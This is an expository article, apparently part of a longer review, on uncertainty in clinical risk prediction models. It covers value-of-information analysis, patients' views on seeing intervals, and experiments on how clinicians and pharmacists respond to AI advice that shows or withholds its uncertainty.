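Errors in a model affect many patients in the same way, so a regulator or funder has a reason to care about uncertainty that a nurse with one patient does not. Suppose 100 patients have the same details as the one whose risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If the estimate is too high, it is probably too high for all of them. Let the unit of gain or loss be the burden of one needless call. Phoning them all gains 150 if their risk is 50% and loses 50 if it is 10%, an average gain of 50. A hospital that learned the true risk first would phone them only if it was 50%, for an average gain of 75. The research is therefore worth 25 for every 100 such patients, and more arrive every year.

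Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, turned this idea into a measure called the expected value of perfect information. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Build the model and record its predictions.
2. Rebuild it on a bootstrap sample, and treat the new predictions as if they were the true risks.
3. Using those risks, calculate the net benefit of the original model, of treating everyone, and of decisions based on the true risks.
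4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and average each of the three results.
5. Take the best option available now (the original model, treating everyone or treating no one) and subtract its net benefit from that of knowing the true risks.

They tried it on 1,000 patients from the heart attack trial, with more aggressive treatment for anyone whose risk of death within 30 days was above 2%. Treating everyone had a net benefit of 0.0478, compared with 0.0484 for using the model and 0.0489 for using the true risks. The value of perfect information was therefore 0.0005, which is equivalent to correctly treating 5 more patients in every 10,000 with no extra needless treatment. The model gained only 0.0006 over treating everyone, so the benefit lost to uncertainty was almost as large as the benefit the model added. When the researchers used all 40,830 patients, the value of perfect information fell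 below 0.00001, and collecting more data of the same kind would have been pointless.

There was also a 27% chance that the model built from 1,000 patients was not the best option. A regulator who insisted on being 95% sure would reject the model and leave doctors treating everyone, which the evidence suggests is slightly worse. Decision theory recommends using the model now, because it is the best option on current evidence, and deciding separately whether to pay for more research. Riley and colleagues quote Vickers and colleagues, who make the same argument and treat too little confidence in the choice as a reason to do more research.

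Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the two decisions are separate only if nobody minds risk and a decision can be reversed without loss. In practice, patients and doctors tend to mind causing harm more than missing a benefit, and a hospital that drops a model has wasted what it spent building the model into its records software and guidelines. These are good reasons to wait for better evidence when a model's expected advantage is small, but weak ones when the advantage is large or the model is easy to switch off.

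Their calculation covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample. It assumes that the form of the model is right and that future patients resemble the ones in the data, and they advise caution with machine learning models. Later work applies the idea to testing a finished model on new patients. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) measures the net benefit a health system can expect to lose because it is unsure whether the model is worth using. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, estimate how much of that loss a study of a given size would recover.

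Riley and colleagues want reviewers and bodies such as NICE to see the uncertainty too. They think a model with very uncertain predictions should count as having a high risk of bias, especially if nobody has tested it well on new patients. They also describe a study by Fanconi and colleagues of cancer patients starting chemotherapy. In that study, a model's predictions of who would need urgent care were less certain for Black patients than for others, a difference that point predictions would have hidden.

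As with sample size, the width of an interval matters only in relation to the decision threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest that where doctors offer statins above a risk of 10%, an interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable, while a much narrower one from 5% to 30% may not be. For patients whose true risk is very close to the threshold, they consider uncertainty about the decision inevitable without an enormous study, but a wrong choice there does little harm.

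### What patients want to know

Both sides can therefore accept that a doctor who has to act today should use the best single estimate, and that researchers should measure how uncertain it is. They disagree more about the role of this uncertainty in the consultation. Riley and colleagues want researchers to quantify the uncertainty of every model's predictions, but do not recommend showing it to every patient by default.

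They consulted groups of patients and members of the public. In discussions for STANDING Together, an initiative on the diversity of health data, participants said they would generally want to know the uncertainty in their own prediction. The Ewing sarcoma group concluded that doctors should include intervals when they explain treatment choices. The member who described the "70% chance of survival" thought an interval would have left the family better informed and given them a chance to weigh the treatment's effectiveness against its side effects. The member considered it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that predictions are uncertain.

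The linear formula only partly addresses this family's concern. A wide interval around a best estimate of 70% survival would not by itself have been a reason to choose a different treatment. But a family who learned that the figure came from a handful of patients might have sought a second opinion or asked whether better evidence existed, and that could have changed the estimate. They might also have wanted to know because the patient's life was at stake. The discussions involved small groups of volunteers, so they cannot show how many patients feel the same way.

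Other evidence suggests that intervals can do harm. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, cite studies suggesting that confidence intervals have little effect on how patients perceive their risk but make them worry more. Riley and colleagues report that an international collaboration on decision aids for patients advises caution, because this kind of uncertainty may be distressing and hard to understand. They also cite a review by Politi and colleagues, who concluded that reactions depend on the person and on how the doctor explains the uncertainty. Riley and colleagues think that hearing that a prediction is precise might instead reassure a patient.

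Thomassen and colleagues mention ways to convey uncertainty other than an interval. One is to use a phrase such as "our best estimate is that you have a 40% risk" and then admit that the exact number is uncertain. Another is a proposal to give a number only when it is reasonably certain. They prefer the effective sample size, though they say the idea needs further study.

Whether to discuss this uncertainty with a patient depends partly on what the patient can do with the information. Riley and colleagues return to the 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might see no reason for a biopsy anywhere in that range. A healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more information before deciding. The member of the Ewing sarcoma group accepted that some patients would rather not know, and asked whether confidence in the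 forecast matters when there is only one treatment. The member thought the patient should decide.

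## Do clinicians decide better when a tool shows its uncertainty?

A wide interval around a risk estimate might prompt a doctor to check again before treating, or it might lead the doctor to ignore a good prediction. Researchers have tested the effect of showing uncertainty in a few small experiments, nearly all with written cases or photographs instead of patients. Showing it helped in some of them, but the gains were small, and it sometimes made people doubt correct advice.

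### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues published an experiment on biased AI advice in *JAMA*. According to McKnight's Senior Living, they asked clinicians to judge from written descriptions what had caused patients' acute respiratory failure (sudden, severe difficulty breathing). The clinicians judged two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants had not known AI could be biased in this way.

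Advice can help overall and still mislead people who were right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. Physicians whose first answer was wrong switched 64.3% of the time when the model was right, but those whose first answer was right kept it only 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, mainly because the model was usually right.

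*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right.

Some clinicians rely too little on AI advice. In the 2025 experiment *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time, so the AI barely improved their accuracy. A display that only adds doubt would not help these doctors, who need to know when to trust the advice.

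Clinicians may also assume that a tool works because nobody has told them otherwise. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence, even when the treatment had no effect. In similar experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, participants did not learn whether the AI was experimental or validated, and the researchers think the participants probably believed it was free of errors.

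### Withholding unreliable predictions

One way to handle a tool's uncertainty is selective prediction, in which the tool withholds its output where it is likely to be unreliable. Developers usually assume that clinicians will decide as well in those cases as they would with no tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption with 259 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners from nine American states.

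Each clinician judged nine written cases of respiratory failure. For each, they rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had contributed, and then chose treatments. They had no AI predictions for the first three cases. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every AI prediction, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction the researchers had marked as unreliable.

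The AI made 135 predictions across the study's 45 cases. It was right only 10% of the time on 28 of them and 91% of the time on the other 107. The best-known results, 66%, 56% and 64%, cover only those 28 predictions. The third row of the table is a weighted average of the first two.

| | No AI | Every prediction shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, 28 mostly wrong predictions | 66% | 56% | 64% |
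| Correct diagnoses, 107 mostly right predictions | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| Correct diagnoses, all 135 | 77% | 79% | 81% |
| Diseases missed, 28 mostly wrong predictions | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed, same 28 | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions, same 28 | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Wrong predictions clearly made clinicians less accurate, and withholding them restored most of the lost accuracy. But withholding predictions also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. Compared with no AI, missed diagnoses rose 18%, from 39% to 46%, which could be due to chance, but missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35%.

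Whether withholding the AI's predictions is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and 100 do not, and the AI would be wrong about most of them. At the rates in the table, withholding its predictions leads to 7 more missed cases and 6 fewer false diagnoses than having no AI, so it is worse than no AI if a missed case is worse than a false diagnosis. Compared with showing the wrong predictions, withholding them leads to 2 more missed cases and 22 fewer false diagnoses, so it is better unless a missed case is more than 11 times as bad as a false diagnosis. These differences are imprecise because each rate in the table has an interval about 20 to 35 percentage points wide.

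Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons for the extra missed cases. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had to answer a question about its meaning correctly before continuing. They may also have paid more attention to the diseases whose predictions they could see. They rated cases with withheld predictions as slightly harder, and the researchers cite evidence that doctors make more diagnostic errors when they reason slowly and deliberately.

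Physician assistants and nurse practitioners relied on the AI more than physicians did. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for physicians, but the study was too small to test this difference.

The withholding was simulated. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and chose by hand which predictions to hide. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions were unreliable, so it would hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. Its effect on accuracy would probably be smaller than in this experiment.

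### Pharmacists checking pills

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the only randomised trial here that tested how displayed uncertainty affects health professionals' decisions. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI help.

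Fifteen pharmacists saw ticks and crosses showing whether the pill's colour, shape, imprint and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 estimates of the probability that the pill was the right one. The histogram had a tall peak when the estimates agreed and was flat when they varied. The AI normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors.

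| AI advice | Bottles per pharmacist | Correct, no AI | Correct, ticks only | Correct, ticks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Rightly accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The no-AI figures come from a separate set of 100 bottles, of which 24 held the wrong drug.

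Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protects against bad advice to accept a wrong drug. Their evidence is two bottles per pharmacist, for which 25 of 30 decisions were correct with the histogram and 23 of 30 without it. There is stronger evidence that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious in general. They rejected more wrong drugs but also more correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower than with ticks alone.

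That caution may still be worthwhile where errors are rare. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. Suppose the AI is right 98.5% of the time and pharmacists respond to each kind of advice as they did in the trial. Among 10,000 prescriptions, 150 would be wrong, with these results:

| | No AI | Ticks only | Ticks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drugs accepted | 28 | 13 | 6 |
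| Right drugs rejected | 530 | 105 | 590 |

Showing the histogram would cause about 75 extra rejections for each extra error caught. Many pharmacies would accept that, since a second check is quick and a wrong drug can be fatal. But this estimate is rough, because people who see one error in 70 bottles may become less watchful than people who see one in four.

Two other papers describe the same 30 pharmacists, so they do not add independent evidence. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the pharmacists' eyes and found that the histogram lengthened the typical time spent looking at the filled bottle from 0.80 to 0.92 seconds, which they see as a sign of extra mental effort. Yet Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists with the histogram decided faster than those with ticks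 alone. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) studied trust in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*. Lester and colleagues reported that the histogram increased trust overall.

### Accuracy on similar past cases

Instead of an interval, a tool could show how often it has been right about similar patients. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, recommend this for doctors based on an experiment with 272 participants. In that experiment, reported in *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited American adults online, not as clinicians, and asked them to use details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year.

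Each participant made 40 judgements after 10 practice ones. One group had no AI, and the other four groups saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy, and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

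Only the groups shown a confidence score or the AI's accuracy for similar people did significantly better than people with no AI. A general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it cannot help anyone decide which predictions to doubt. Accuracy for similar people worked no better than a simple confidence score, which weakens the case for preferring it.

The original results give only weak support to Gurney and colleagues' further claim that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original study, the researchers chose cases so that the displayed reliability was misleadingly high for half of the AI's errors. On those errors, people who saw either confidence scores or accuracy for similar people were more likely to follow the AI than people who saw only the prediction. Those who saw accuracy for similar people followed it slightly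 less often than those who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing reliability helped people catch errors only when the reliability figure was low.

Older results from other lay participants are consistent with this. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to judge incomes, credit risks and students' grades. People were more accurate when they saw the AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers had used the true answers to check that the displayed uncertainty was informative, which a hospital cannot do for a patient whose outcome is still unknown.

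Results from lay people may not apply to clinicians. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 study of skin images in which every way of explaining an AI's prediction improved the accuracy of non-experts, mostly by helping them recognise harmless moles. Clinicians had the harder task of listing the possible diagnoses.

### Confidence and trust

Many studies measure how clinicians feel about a display, which is easier than measuring whether they decide better, but the two results can differ. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists using a tool that explained its predictions became significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

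The effect of displayed uncertainty on these feelings also varies. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Faster review is useful if the outlines are right, but it could also mean that physicians look less carefully at wrong ones.

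*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), by contrast, found that experts who planned nurses' shifts were less confident when a forecast came with its uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so the drop in confidence was not a sign of worse decisions. It may even be useful, because clinicians can be overconfident. When Gale and colleagues told mental health staff that the chance of a patient's outcome was 50%, most still claimed a better chance than that.

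Clinicians' stated preferences are even weaker evidence. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), clinicians rated plots with calibrated intervals as clear, trustworthy and useful. One said the plots could help with decisions if there were more information on their accuracy. The ratings do not show whether the clinicians would have made better decisions with the plots.

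### Counts, pictures and words

Few deployed tools show intervals, but all of them have to present a risk in some form. One option is natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single starting group. They make some calculations much easier. In the invented readmission cohort, 14% of patients return, and a 20% cut-off flags 43% of those who return and 16% of those who do not. To find the chance that a flagged patient returns, a nurse given those percentages must calculate

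(0.14 × 0.43) / (0.14 × 0.43 + 0.86 × 0.16) = 30%

The same facts can be stated as counts. Of the 140 patients who return, 60 have a flag, and so do 140 of the 860 who do not return. The nurse can see that 60 of the 200 flagged patients return. Behzad and colleagues cite research showing that people often neglect how common an outcome is when they reason with probabilities, and the counts keep that information visible.

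An icon array shows a risk as a picture, such as 100 small figures with 30 coloured in for a 30% risk. It shows outcome uncertainty well because the reader sees both the people who have the event and those who do not. But a single array doesn't show estimate uncertainty, because the same 30 figures would represent a risk known to be between 29% and 31% and one that could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

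Words such as "likely" convey less information than a numerical probability. Jabbour and colleagues' tool showed a score from 0 to 100 on a bar labelled from "unlikely" to "likely". The researchers had rescaled the scores so that 50 was the cut-off for each disease, whatever the underlying probability. A score of 60 therefore did not mean a 60% risk, and a clinician who read it that way could overestimate the probability of a rare disease.

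How a tool's errors are described may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, 175 students imagined they were clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of cells. Some were told that the AI was "80% correct", some that it was "20% wrong", which is mathematically the same, and others were told nothing. The researchers concluded that a warning about errors made students less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

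Once people can see the uncertainty, how it is shown may matter less. In a second experiment with 600 lay people, Marusich and colleagues compared a single value with a range of values, and a dial with a plot made of dots, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. The tasks were unrelated to health and did not involve explaining results to patients, which is where counts and pictures might help most.

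### A planned test with clinicians

A trial planned at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) would more directly compare intervals against probabilities shown alone. It is due to enrol 100 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, according to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In May 2026, UCSF still listed the trial (NCT07457840) as not yet open to participants.

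Each clinician will read eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the patient's history. They will then see an AI prediction and estimate the probabilities again. The predictions will vary in three ways:

- with or without a 95% interval
- as a standard predicted probability, or as a probability updated by Bayes' rule
- accurate or deliberately misleading, with half of each clinician's cases in each group

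Bayes' rule updates a probability with new evidence by multiplying the initial odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the diagnosis. If a doctor starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the AI's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6, the new odds are 1.5 and the probability is 60%. A doctor who starts at 5% would reach only 24% with the same evidence. A standard prediction gives both doctors the same number and leaves them to combine it with their own judgement.

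The design can separate the effect of an interval from the effect of the update, and show whether either helps clinicians recover from misleading advice. The researchers will program the AI's output in advance, so the results will depend heavily on the intervals they choose. Clinicians would take a wide interval around a misleading prediction as a warning and a narrow one as reassurance. Half of the predictions will be misleading, far more than in a tool fit for use, so clinicians may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The main outcome is diagnostic accuracy on paper cases.

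### When a forecast changes nothing

A well-presented risk estimate can still have no effect on care. In SUPPORT, a large American trial published in 1995, researchers gave doctors estimated probabilities of survival for their seriously ill hospital patients, but this did not change the care patients received. Because the doctors saw probabilities, the result can't be explained by their seeing only a date or a label.

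Interviews in Singapore suggest why a forecast may go unused. Since 2023, Singapore General Hospital has used a machine learning model called CARES-ML to predict death within 30 days of surgery and intensive care stays longer than 24 hours. Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it before operations. They found it promising for ambiguous cases but saw little added value in routine ones, where its predictions matched what they already thought. They also did not know which inputs the model used or what they should do about a high risk, and the hierarchy between professions left it unclear who was responsible for acting. Adding an interval to the prediction would not solve any of these problems. The interviews recorded opinions about the tool, so they do not show whether it changed care.

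### Few studies measure patient outcomes

None of the experiments on displayed uncertainty or withheld predictions measured whether real patients fared better. Reviews of the wider evidence on AI support find a similar gap. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, rates the certainty of evidence as low for improvements in diagnosis and very low for effects on referrals and tests.

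Part of the reason is that the effect on deaths would be small. Suppose 10% of patients die when doctors diagnose them correctly and 15% when they do not, and a better display cuts wrong diagnoses from 35% to 30%. Deaths would fall from 11.75% to 11.5%. A trial would need about 260,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it assigned whole hospitals instead of individual patients. Researchers would need far fewer patients if they measured something closer to the decision, such as how soon patients get the right treatment. They could also look for a larger effect by enrolling patients whose predicted risk is near the decision threshold, where an interval or a second test is most likely to change what the doctor does.
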